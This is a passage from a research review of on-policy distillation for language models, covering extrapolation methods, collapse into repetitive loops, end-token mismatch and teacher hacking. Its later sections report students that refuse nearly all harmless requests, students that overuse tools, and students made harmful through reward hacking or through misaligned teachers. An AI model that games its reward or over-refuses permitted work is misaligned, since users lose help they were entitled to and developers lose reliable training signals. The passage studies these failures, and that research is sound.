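| Student and subject | Start | Ordinary | λ = 1.25 | Ratio as main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking, mathematics | 45.8 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking, mathematics | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, mathematics | 60.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
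| Gemma 4 E4B, code | 55.2 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 49.5 |

The new method had the highest average of the three in all 21 combinations of student, mode and subject, but every method made Gemma worse at code than before training. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) later reported that both ordinary distillation and the new method improved performance in mathematics in every language tested.

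In tests with Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the ratio with the ordinary reward lowered scores by 2.2 to 8.3 points, so the ratio accounts for most of the advantage. Removing the sign rule changed scores by at most 1.2 points, in either direction. But these runs lasted only 100 steps. In a longer run by Fang and colleagues, where the reward was the student's own log-ratio to its base model, removing a similar rule made the student's answers collapse to 5 to 13 tokens.

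### Extreme ratios

Using a single λ for every token can amplify the least reliable ratios most. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 1%. The ratio is 10,000, although the teacher rarely writes the token. The formula for p* gives it 9% at λ = 1.25 and 50% at λ = 1.5. If the teacher's 1% was a small error, extrapolation turns it into a large one. Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of reward hacking causes the instability at λ = 1.5.

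Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *REOPD* that the best λ also depends on the task. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B and teachers whose scores nearly match those in the original experiments. With one teacher, the best fixed value was 1.25 on mathematics and 1.5 on code. At 1.25, the code student scored 61.7, compared with 62.5 for ordinary distillation, whereas Yang and colleagues had found a 1.3-point gain. The two groups average the code benchmarks differently, but weighting each benchmark equally does not restore the gain.

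REOPD replaces the fixed factor with one for each token:

λ_token = 1 + γ · q

The number γ is a shared limit between 0 and 1, which the method adjusts as training proceeds. The weight q falls from 1 towards 0 as the teacher and student disagree more about the token:

q = exp(−(e^d − d − 1)/0.007), where d = log π_T(token) − log π(token)

When the teacher's probability is about 10% higher than the student's, q is 0.48, but when it is 35% higher, q is below 0.001. The student therefore imitates the teacher on every token but goes beyond it only where their probabilities are close.

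With one teacher, REOPD scored 47.7 on mathematics and 63.5 on code, compared with 47.5 and 63.6 for the best fixed values of λ. The mathematics lead is only seven more correct answers out of 3,840, so the main benefit is that developers need not search for a separate λ for each task. Setting q to 1 for every token lowered the mathematics score to 43.4. Because that version could apply a λ of up to 2 everywhere, the drop is better evidence that strong uniform extrapolation is harmful than that q helps at moderate strength. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement between teacher and student does not guarantee correctness. When both make the same mistake, q is high and does little to limit extrapolation.

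Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, directly cap the KL divergence between the student's target and the teacher's distribution at each position. A cap of 1, which they used in two of their three settings, would limit the rare token in the example to a probability of about 36%, however large λ became. They also combine two directions, one away from the teacher's earlier model and one away from the student's.

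| Teacher → student | Ordinary | Fixed λ | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B → Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |

In the first setting, removing the cap lowered the score by 3.9 points and removing extrapolation altogether lowered it by 13.0, so extrapolation helped a great deal when capped. In the third setting, no earlier version of the teacher was available, so the student's starting model served as the reference. This was the only setting where fixed extrapolation did worse than ordinary distillation. That fits the case for reward correction, though Yang and colleagues had seen gains with the same substitute reference and smaller students. Each result comes from one training run.

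### Extrapolating hidden representations

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, apply the same idea to a model's hidden representations instead of its token probabilities. For each layer and token position they use in training, the student's target is

h_T + (λ − 1) · (h_T − h_ref)

where h_T and h_ref are the representations of the teacher and of its earlier model on the same text. The student learns to reproduce the target itself, without a reward for a sampled token. Li and colleagues argue that probabilities hide much of what reinforcement learning changed. In one teacher, the directions that held 80% of the change in the last layer's representations accounted for only 30% of the change in the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities.

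The experiments tested four teachers, each trained from its student's starting model, on three sets of competition problems. Both kinds of extrapolation used λ = 1.25.

| Starting model | Start | Teacher | Probabilities, λ = 1 | Probabilities, λ = 1.25 | Representations, λ = 1 | Representations, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
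| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 18.3 |

Extrapolating representations raised the student's average above the teacher's in all four cases, though three of the margins were within normal variation between runs. The direction mattered as well as the distance. With R1-Distill-1.5B, moving the target equally far in a random direction gave 55.0.

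Extrapolating probabilities, by contrast, never reached the teacher's level, which conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise from using one sampled token at each position, since the noise that extrapolation adds grows with (λ − 1)². But they also found that total noise was lowest near λ = 1.14. Their formula is a parabola in λ, so noise should be slightly lower at 1.25 than at 1, and noise therefore cannot easily explain the failure at 1.25.

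Training for too long may be a better explanation. With R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy at λ = 1.25 peaked within 150 steps and then declined until training ended at step 500. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 steps and warned that continuing could make results worse. In three of the four cases, even ordinary distillation left the student worse than it started, so extrapolation was not the only problem.

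The representation method works only if the student and teacher share an architecture and a starting model, which rules out teachers from other model families. Li and colleagues also warn that a student trained to go beyond its teacher may exaggerate any biases or errors that the teacher picked up in reinforcement learning. Their tests measured only mathematical accuracy, so they could not detect this exaggeration.

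## When students collapse into text their teacher scores highly

Distillation can leave a student worse than it started, and average accuracy gives little idea of what went wrong. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the text students produced, comparing a run that worked with one in which the student ended up writing long, repetitive responses. The teacher scored these responses highly, even though it almost never writes such text itself.

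The score in these experiments is the ordinary distillation reward, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, averaged over the tokens of a response. It differs from a DPO ratio because the second model is the student, which changes throughout training, rather than a fixed reference model.

### One success and one collapse

In the successful run, the student was R1-Distill-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. Before the student was trained, the score therefore compared the teacher with its own starting model, as an implicit reward does. In the other run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, a fully post-trained chat model, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. That score compared two models that differed in both size and stage of development.

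Each run lasted 100 rounds of 256 responses. The results below are for three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The length limit was 16,384 tokens in the first run and 8,192 in the second.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length | Hit the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
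| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training curves showed no sign of the collapse. The loss and the average score converged as smoothly in the second run as in the first.

The collapsed student had also learned its teacher's ranking of responses. Cui and colleagues took the 10% of the untrained student's responses that the teacher scored highest and the 10% it scored lowest, then measured how far apart training had moved the student's log-probabilities for the two groups. The gap grew to 0.07 in the successful run and to about 26 in the collapsed one. The larger gap could come mostly from the low-scoring responses becoming extremely improbable, but either way, training had shifted the student's probabilities in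 favor of the responses its teacher scored higher.

In both runs, the untrained student already assigned high probability to the trained student's responses. In the successful run, Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve, after 256 attempts at each of 90 problems, extra attempts where needed and a check by hand. The untrained student solved 73 and the trained one 65, but the researchers searched harder for the untrained student's solutions, so the true difference is smaller. Training raised the success rate per attempt on 90.6% of the problems the untrained student could already solve. Distillation in these runs mostly changed how often the student produced responses it was already capable of, so the results depend heavily on which of those responses score highly.

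### What the scores favoured before training

Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses into ten equal groups by score. With JustRL-1.5B as teacher, responses in the higher-scoring groups were more often correct and were shorter, approaching the teacher's average length. With Qwen3-4B as teacher, responses in the higher-scoring groups were longer, hit the length limit more often and contained more repetition, and almost none were correct even in the top group.

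Some responses in the top group were not mathematics. One, to a problem about a walk to a coffee shop, consists almost entirely of "T 10" repeated 2,043 times. Another repeats the meaningless string ".slfwith" on more than 2,000 lines. The student wrote both before any distillation, so the behaviour was already present but rare, and training made it common.

The test has two gaps. The untrained Qwen student was right only about once in 500 attempts, so there were hardly any correct responses to rank. The result therefore shows that the score favoured degenerate answers among wrong ones, but not that the teacher scored wrong answers above right ones. In the JustRL run, the student produced no severe repetition, so we don't know whether JustRL-1.5B would have scored a loop any lower than Qwen3-4B did.

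### Why repeated text scores well

A teacher that never writes loops can still give them high scores because each token's score depends on the text before it. The teacher would be very unlikely to start repeating "T 10", but after several hundred repetitions, any competent language model will predict another one.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, measured this effect with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. They built prefixes from loops the student had produced, varying the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold and made the teacher's predictions more certain. In one response that repeated "You are a helpful assistant", both models always ranked the same next token as most likely, and the median divergence fell to 0.0004.

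Yu and colleagues then cut off the student's repetitive responses 200 tokens after the loop began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. In 93% of cases the teacher continued the loop. During distillation, the share of repetitive responses to a fixed set of prompts rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. They call the mechanism student-induced teacher hacking, because the student's earlier text leads the teacher to score further repetition highly.

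A response can score highly just because the two models agree on it, since the expected score is minus the KL divergence between them. Most scores are therefore negative, and a score near zero is good. Suppose a real attempt at a problem takes 1,000 tokens and averages −0.05 per token, for a total of −50. A response that falls into a loop might lose 20 before the loop starts, then 0.0004 on each of 8,000 repeated tokens, for a total of about −23. Its average is −0.003 per token, far better than the real attempt's.

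Training then favours the loop even though the loop never gets a positive score. When nearly all scores are negative, most updates lower probabilities. Cui and colleagues point out that the responses with the least negative scores lose the least probability, so they become more likely relative to the rest.

Averaging the score over length makes this worse, because a long stretch of harmless filler dilutes the penalty for earlier mistakes. A student can also raise its average by stopping after the opening of a response, if the opening scores well and the reasoning after it scores badly. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems and reports an example of each. One student's responses lengthened sharply while its accuracy fell, and another ended up writing only a very short, safe introduction. The average score rose in both cases.

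### Keeping the loops out of training

If training amplifies loops already present in the student's responses, removing those responses from training should help even with the same teacher. Cui and colleagues tested this by masking responses that reached the length limit, so that they no longer contributed to the loss. The masked run at first followed the original one towards collapse, then recovered. The averages below cover the three AIME competitions and AMC, which is easier. Before distillation, the student averaged 1.44%.

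| Teacher | Ordinary distillation | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% |

With the 4B teacher, masking left only about a tenth of the responses contributing to the loss, and the student did better than when it learned from all of them. The benefit was much less clear with the 8B teacher, where two of the four scores fell. Using a larger teacher also did not prevent the problem. The average scores without masking were almost identical, and the 8B and 30B models produced a similar pattern of failure.

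Cui and colleagues' other remedy was a warm start, in which they replaced the base student with a version already fine-tuned on text generated by Qwen3-4B. This student rarely produced loops, never collapsed and reached 16.38%. That figure is not directly comparable with the masked result, because the fine-tuned student was better at mathematics before distillation began.

Yu and colleagues changed which tokens the student learns from. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained only on the 60% of tokens where it and its teacher agreed most, its accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose only from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training only on the 20% where they disagreed most raised accuracy to 14.6%, but responses also became longer, averaging almost 30,000 tokens, so the student was still failing to stop.

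Their full method, TIDE, adds two corrections. The first replaces a negative score s with 2(e^(s/2) − 1), which never falls below −2, so a few tokens with almost no probability under the teacher cannot dominate an update. The second raises the probability of tokens that are likely under the teacher but that the student almost never writes. Ordinary distillation cannot teach these tokens, because it scores only what the student has sampled. At 95.5% of the positions where the teacher's most likely token was outside the student's top 16, four samples from the student had less than a 1% chance of including it.

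TIDE reached 20.3%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary distillation, and cut the average length from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, TIDE added only 1 point, so most of its benefit seems to come from repairing runs that would otherwise fail.

### Filtering by verified outcome

When a program can check the final answer, developers can compare the score with the result. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RA-OPD, a method that keeps a correct response only if its score is zero or above and a wrong response only if its score is zero or below. It then applies ordinary distillation to the responses it kept.

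The filter consistently improved results. With a Qwen3-8B teacher trained by reinforcement learning, a Qwen3-4B-Base student averaged 45.9% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% under ordinary distillation. A Qwen3-8B-Base student averaged 49.4%, compared with 44.3%. On three programming benchmarks, a 4B student averaged 59.0% instead of 55.0%. The filter added about 2% to the training time.

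Gan and colleagues' explanation for the improvement is less convincing. They describe the discarded responses as cases of misleading guidance. But scores are negative on average whatever the quality of the response, and in the 8B run 94% of all responses scored below zero. The filter discarded 49% of responses. At most 6% of all responses can have been wrong answers with positive scores, so at least 88% of the discarded responses were correct. By the same arithmetic, at least 88% of the responses it kept were wrong, so RA-OPD was training the student mostly on its own mistakes.

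An ablation also suggests that the discarded responses were still useful for training. Trained on those alone, the 8B student improved from 26.3% to 43.4%, less than a point behind ordinary distillation. The score of a whole response can thus have the wrong sign while the student still learns from its individual token scores. Like PRIME, RA-OPD also uses verified answers, so its gains don't show that the teacher's score is reliable. None of these runs involved the kind of collapse that Cui and colleagues studied, so we can't tell whether the filter would prevent it.

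### When a stronger teacher guides worse

A teacher's own accuracy is a poor predictor, before training, of whether its score can be trusted on a particular student's text. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, then used each as a teacher for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the larger teacher averaged 65.4% and the smaller one 50.2%, but the larger teacher's student averaged 26.7%, compared with 28.1% for the smaller teacher's student.

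It is hard to say how much worse the stronger teacher was. Wang and colleagues describe a student of the 4B teacher that stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, in runs that limited extreme token scores, but they report 13.5% for the same combination in their final results. In those final results, the two teachers' students were only half a point apart on average, so the safer conclusion is that 15 points of extra teacher accuracy did not improve the student.

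To explain the reversal, they propose a measure called informativeness:

informativeness = average score of correct responses − average score of incorrect responses

Both averages are over the student's own responses. A positive value means the teacher's score points towards correct answers, and a negative value means it points away from them. A developer can compute this value before training starts, using a sample of student responses, a way to check the answers and one pass through the teacher.

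Among four teachers, the 4B model trained with reinforcement learning had negative informativeness throughout. Informativeness stayed near zero for two ordinary Qwen3 models, whose students improved quickly before levelling off. The best teacher, the 1.7B model trained with reinforcement learning, started out negative and became positive only later, so a developer who screened teachers by initial informativeness would have rejected it. The measure seems more useful for monitoring a run than for choosing a teacher, and four teachers are too few to set a threshold. The measure also has to be averaged over correct responses, which a student as weak as the one in the collapsed run rarely produces.

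Limiting extreme scores helped, though the best method depended on the teacher. Clipping, which moves any token score outside a fixed range to the nearest limit, raised the 4B teacher's student from 26.7% to 28.1%. A logarithmic scale, which shrinks a score of −10 to about −2.4 but keeps the scores in order, worked better with the 1.7B teacher (28.1% to 30.4%) and made almost no difference with the 4B teacher.

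The ranking of the teachers also depends on the student. When the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B instead of the base model, the 4B teacher gave better results on three of four competitions, although two of those leads were under 1 point. The validity of a teacher's score therefore depends on which model wrote the text.

### Mismatch as the rival explanation

That dependence is central to a different account of the collapse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) first reported the failure that Cui and colleagues reproduced, and attribute it to a mismatch in how the two models reason. They measure the match by overlap, the share of tokens that appear in both models' lists of most probable next tokens.

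Their main evidence comes from training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two teachers of similar ability. One was the chat model Qwen3-4B. The other was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning, which resembled the student more because it had never been through chat training. The second teacher had the higher overlap at the start and produced the better student. The two runs later reached similar overlap, but the difference in accuracy remained. The warm start also fits this account. Li and colleagues trained the base model on 200,000 of the teacher's responses to create the fine-tuned student that Cui and colleagues used, and this student's overlap with the teacher was much higher from the outset.

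Masking is the best evidence that mismatch is not sufficient for collapse. It doesn't change the teacher, the initial student or the prompts, so the initial mismatch is the same, yet the student recovers. Whether mismatch causes collapse therefore depends on which responses the student learns from.

Some of Li and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with an account based only on mismatch between models, because even a well-matched teacher became less helpful deep into a student's text. They distilled JustRL-1.5B into R1-Distill-1.5B, the same well-matched pair that succeeded for Cui and colleagues, with different length limits. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, overlap dropped sharply late in training, and the trouble began at the ends of responses and spread towards the beginning. In a related test, the teacher finished long responses that the student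 had started. It was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate when it took over after 16,000.

Training can also fail when the teacher's scores distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. R1-Distill-7B did not improve R1-Distill-1.5B at all, while JustRL-1.5B did, even though R1-Distill-7B is slightly better at mathematics. A randomly chosen correct response from the student outscored an incorrect one 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher and 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Distill-7B's token scores pulled in conflicting directions and partly cancelled, but they have not tested this. In this comparison, a score's ranking accuracy did not predict whether training on it would improve the student.

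### A mismatch in how the models stop

A third, much more mundane explanation is a mismatch in the special token that a language model produces to end a response. Base models and chat models often use different ones. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that this mismatch alone can teach a student never to stop. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same two models as in the collapsed run.

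The base student ends its text with an end-of-document token, while the teacher uses an end-of-turn token. Suppose that, at the end of an answer, the student gives the end-of-document token a probability of 80%, while the teacher gives it 1% and the end-of-turn token 85%. Both models give stopping a high probability, but the student's token receives a score of log(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4. The teacher's token would score better, but the student gives it a probability of around one in 100 billion, so the student never samples that token and never learns to use it. During training, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 80% to almost zero. Many responses reached the right answer early and then continued, which may explain how accuracy could rise in the collapsed run while nearly every response hit the limit.

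Adding up the probabilities of all the end tokens and scoring them as a single action greatly reduced the growth in length for pairs of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The two Gemma models had the same official list of end tokens and differed only in which one they used. In the example, this correction changes the score to log(0.86/0.8), or about +0.07. Telling the software to accept either token as the end of a response did not help, because the penalty remained.

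End tokens could also explain some of the evidence for the other two accounts. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's responses also teaches it the teacher's end token, so the success of the warm start fits all three explanations. The teacher that Li and colleagues made from a base model probably kept the base model's end token, which could account for part of its advantage. A response that loops until it reaches the limit contains no end token, so it doesn't receive the penalty that every finished response does. This may account for some of the high scores that Cui and colleagues found for truncated responses.

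End tokens are only part of the explanation, though. If they were all of it, masking should not have worked, because the finished responses that remain in training still end with the penalized token. Yang and colleagues also distilled the final version of another model, K2-Horizon-7B, into its own pretrained checkpoint. Even with the correction, responses still grew longer late in training until almost all of them hit the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that one contributor to the early growth in length is that distillation usually credits each token only with its own score, so the end token gets no credit for avoiding the disagreement that further text would bring. They do not explain the late collapse.

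### Whether reward hacking is the right name

The exact optimum of the distillation objective is the teacher itself, which does not loop, so in that sense the student's loops do not reveal a flaw in the objective. But a 1.7B base model cannot become Qwen3-4B in 100 rounds, and of the responses it can produce, loops come closest to matching the teacher. It is fair to call this "reward hacking", since the score improved through behaviour that nobody wanted. It is less clear that the teacher scored mathematics badly, because the loops contained hardly any mathematics. To measure how far a student drifts from the true goal as it fits its teacher more closely, researchers need a setting where that goal is known.

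Mismatch can also lead to reward hacking. A student whose text is unlike the teacher's will get poor scores for its real attempts at an answer, so a loop's near-zero score is better by comparison, and training exploits the difference. Comparing the successful and collapsed runs cannot show how much mismatch and reward hacking each contributed, because the runs differed in teacher, student, prompts and length limit. Repeating the collapsed run with corrected end tokens, with truncated responses masked, and with both changes would be a way to find out using little compute. Scoring the Qwen student's loops with JustRL-1.5B would be another. If those scores were also high, the successful run succeeded because its student never wrote loops.

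## Whether a student that matches its teacher drifts from the intended goal

Measuring drift from the intended goal requires knowing what an ideal model would write, and for real tasks nobody does. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, therefore used a third model as the ideal. Their students drifted when trained many times on a fixed set of teacher responses, but not when trained on newly written ones. The collapses reported in 2026 happened on newly written responses, so training on new responses does not protect students in every case.

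### A chain of three models

The third model, called the oracle, is correct by definition. The teacher learns from a limited number of the oracle's responses, which makes it an imperfect copy, and the student learns from the teacher. Two distances then describe the student:

- KL(π_T ‖ π), from the teacher to the student, which distillation tries to reduce
- KL(π_oracle ‖ π), from the oracle to the student, which developers care about but normally can't measure

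Teacher hacking occurs when the student's distance to the teacher keeps falling while its distance to the oracle rises. For example, suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B. The oracle writes A 60% of the time and the teacher writes it 80% of the time.

| Student's probability of A | Distance to teacher | Distance to oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.193 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 0.092 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 0.023 |
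| 80% | 0 | 0.105 |

Training helps until the student reaches 60%. After that it does harm, although the student is still getting closer to its teacher.

Tiapkin and colleagues measured both distances on prompts the student had not trained on. This distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which the student also stops getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters. Each teacher and student first trained on the oracle's responses. Each student then made 50 passes through the distillation prompts, learning from its teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The tasks were summarizing news articles, translating English into German and following general instructions.

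### Fixed and fresh responses

In the main experiment, an 800M teacher trained a 250M student to summarize. The fixed dataset had one teacher response for each of 200,000 prompts. On this data, the student's distance to the teacher kept falling, while its distance to the oracle fell and then rose. When either the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every batch, both distances fell throughout. The same difference between fixed and fresh data appeared on the other two tasks and with other training losses. Stopping after one to three passes avoided the rise even on fixed data.

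Tiapkin and colleagues identify the diversity of the data as the main factor. They kept the total number of responses constant but used half as many prompts with two responses each, or a fifth as many with five each. The student's distance to the teacher hardly changed, but it ended up further from the oracle. The same change had almost no effect on translation, perhaps because the short sentences in that task were not very diverse to begin with. Adding a second or third response to every prompt helped, as did drawing some batches from the student's current responses. When 10% of batches came from the student, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the hacking disappeared.

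The name "teacher hacking" fits these results only partly, because it implies that a student does worse by fitting a flawed teacher too closely. The students trained on fresh data came closer than those trained on fixed data to both the teacher (a distance of about 7, compared with about 9) and the oracle (about 17, compared with about 19). Repeating the same responses 50 times therefore seems to have done more harm than the teacher's flaws.

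The difference between teacher hacking and overfitting was also small in some runs. When the 800M model taught the 77M one on fixed data, the distance to the teacher rose slightly as well, and Tiapkin and colleagues classify this as overfitting. When the 250M model taught the 77M one, that distance stopped falling but did not rise, and they count this as teacher hacking.

Fresh data also can't remove errors that the teacher makes consistently, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy those errors too, whoever wrote the training text. The T5 students were still far from matching their teachers when training ended, so the experiments don't show what happens when a student gets much closer.

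On fresh data, the student's distance from its teacher followed a straight line when plotted against training time on logarithmic axes. Teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line, so developers could watch for such departures in real training runs without needing an oracle.

### Why fresh responses did not prevent the later collapses

The T5 experiments and the collapsed run that Cui and colleagues studied differ in more than the source of the data.

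| | T5 experiments | Collapsed Qwen run |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the fresh responses | Teacher or student | Student |
| Student before distillation | Trained on the oracle's responses, like its teacher | Only pretrained, while its teacher was a chat model |
| Maximum response length | 80 to 256 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Signal at each position | Teacher's probabilities for all tokens | Teacher's probability for the token the student wrote |
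| Standard of truth | Distance to the oracle | Correct answers to mathematics problems |

Fresh responses prevent a student from memorizing a fixed dataset, but they don't prevent it from writing loops, and a student that already writes some will keep adding them to its training data. The T5 students had little opportunity to write loops because their initial training on the oracle's responses resembled the warm start that prevented collapse in the Qwen experiments, and a summary of at most 128 tokens has no room for thousands of repetitions.

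The measures also average over different text. The main distance in the T5 experiments uses the teacher's responses. A looping student gives the teacher's ordinary answers a low probability, so it would do badly on this measure. The distillation score uses the student's own tokens, so a loop can raise it without making the student more likely to write what the teacher writes. The "student-induced teacher hacking" that Yu and colleagues described may therefore not meet the 2025 definition, which requires the student to approach the teacher as a whole. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the T5 students also avoided hacking on fresh data when the training loss and both distances used reverse KL, which averages over the student's responses.

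Whether the student drifted also depends on the standard of truth. Accuracy rose slightly in the collapsed run, so by that standard the student had moved towards the goal. Its distance to an oracle would probably have grown, since a sensible oracle would not repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Repeating the three-model experiment with long responses and a student that had only been pretrained would show whether fresh data still helps under those conditions.

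### Exaggerated refusals

A "misaligned" student may write degenerate text, exaggerate a tendency of its teacher, or give harmful advice and make harmful choices. Users notice degenerate text at once, but the other two problems can occur in fluent answers.

Refusals are a clear case of a student exaggerating its teacher's behavior. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but a student trained with one version of on-policy distillation refused nearly all of them.

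That version was sequence-level distillation, which credits each token with the agreement between student and teacher on everything that follows. The more common token-level version looks only at the next token. Strauss and colleagues prove that a sequence-level update has the same effect on the student's next-token scores as a token-level update from an altered teacher:

π̃_T(token) ∝ π_T(token) · exp(−D(token))

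Here D(token) is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after that token. The altered teacher gives more probability to openings after which the two models' continuations are similar, even if the real teacher rarely uses those openings.

Suppose the teacher opens with a refusal 17.5% of the time and with a helpful answer 82.5% of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the continuations might diverge by only 1 after a refusal and by 5 after a helpful opening. The altered teacher then refuses with a probability of

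0.175 · e^(−1) / (0.175 · e^(−1) + 0.825 · e^(−5)) ≈ 92%

The bias disappears once the student matches the teacher's continuations equally well after every opening, but this can take a very long time. Strauss and colleagues prove that sequence-level distillation takes time that grows exponentially with L² in a simplified task where a model must choose the right branch at each of L steps. Token-level distillation needs a number of updates that grows only in proportion to L · log L.

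In the refusal experiment, token-level distillation moved the student closer to the teacher, so that it refused fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones. Sequence-level distillation also caused excessive refusals when Gemma-3-27B was the teacher and Gemma-3-4B the student. The excessive refusals therefore came from the training objective, and testing the teacher alone would not have revealed them.

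*SafeSteer* (2026) reports the reverse with a different distillation method. Its safety teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students did not refuse excessively. A teacher's refusal rate therefore does not reliably predict its student's.

### Overuse of tools

Language models that work as agents must decide when to call a tool, such as a search engine, and when to answer directly. In *Diagnosing and Calibrating Tool-Call Boundary Drift in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a student with two teachers. All three models started from Qwen3.5-9B. One teacher had learned from examples ending in a tool call, and the other from examples ending in a direct answer. Each training prompt went to the teacher for its type, and the student wrote about 80% of the training responses.

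On a balanced test, the distilled student called a tool for 91.5% of the prompts that needed one, but also for 14.2% of those that needed a direct answer. Ordinary supervised training on the same kinds of examples led to fewer calls in both cases. In longer simulated conversations, the distilled student repeated an identical call in 17.7% of turns.

Overall training statistics did not reveal the cause. Tool-call prompts supplied no more tokens than other prompts, and the student diverged no more from its teacher on them. But 1% of tokens accounted for 41% of the divergence. Shen and colleagues suggest that some of these tokens have unusual influence, because a marker that opens a tool call determines everything that follows. Their remedy, Soft Clamp, limits the largest token divergences. It reduced unnecessary calls to 9.0%, but it also reduced necessary calls to 86.5%. Accuracy on the balanced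 test was about 89% with or without Soft Clamp, so the student called tools less often but was no better at distinguishing necessary calls from unnecessary ones.

The opening marker can't be the whole explanation, because limiting only the first four tokens of each response did not reproduce the benefit. The loss calculation probably contributed too, because it compared the models only on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens. When the direct-answer teacher ranks the tool-call marker below those, the loss does not directly lower the student's probability of writing it.

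"Exaggerated tendency" only loosely describes this case. The student learned a habit that was right for one teacher's prompts and also applied it to the other teacher's prompts. Testing the student's decision to call a tool detects this, but measuring its average distance to each teacher would not.

### Harmful advice and choices

In tests by several groups, students became more harmful after training on the log-probabilities of teachers that the researchers had deliberately made harmful. No published test seems to show a student becoming harmful by exploiting errors in an ordinary teacher's scores. Nobody seems to have tested students for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, after this kind of training.

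The most direct evidence comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned aligned models on a narrow set of harmful responses, such as bad medical advice, then used the fine-tuned models to teach the original models on harmless prompts. The student wrote every response, and the teacher supplied only log-probabilities for the student's tokens.

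With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of answers that were coherent but harmful rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Training the student to imitate the teachers' text, with anything harmful filtered out, raised it to 57.6%. When the prompts were mathematics problems instead, the share reached only 24.5%, even with about six times as many prompts.

Askin and colleagues then checked whether training had only amplified harmful answers that the student already wrote occasionally. They filtered out such answers before each update, which left 80 to 85% of the responses. After three passes, the student was as harmful as one trained without the filter. By contrast, masking truncated responses had helped students recover from loops.

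One likely reason is that the teacher and student share a starting model, so the initial score is the implicit reward of the teacher's harmful fine-tuning. That reward covers every token, including those in harmless answers. The score worked on text the teacher had not written, in that it passed on what the teacher had learned, but what it passed on was harmful.

This case meets the definition of teacher hacking because the student moves towards its teacher and away from the intended goal. It needs no exploitation, however, because the student started closer to the goal than the teacher did, like the 60% student in the example with two responses. Distillation can also move a student back towards the goal. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, harmful answers fell to nearly the original level.

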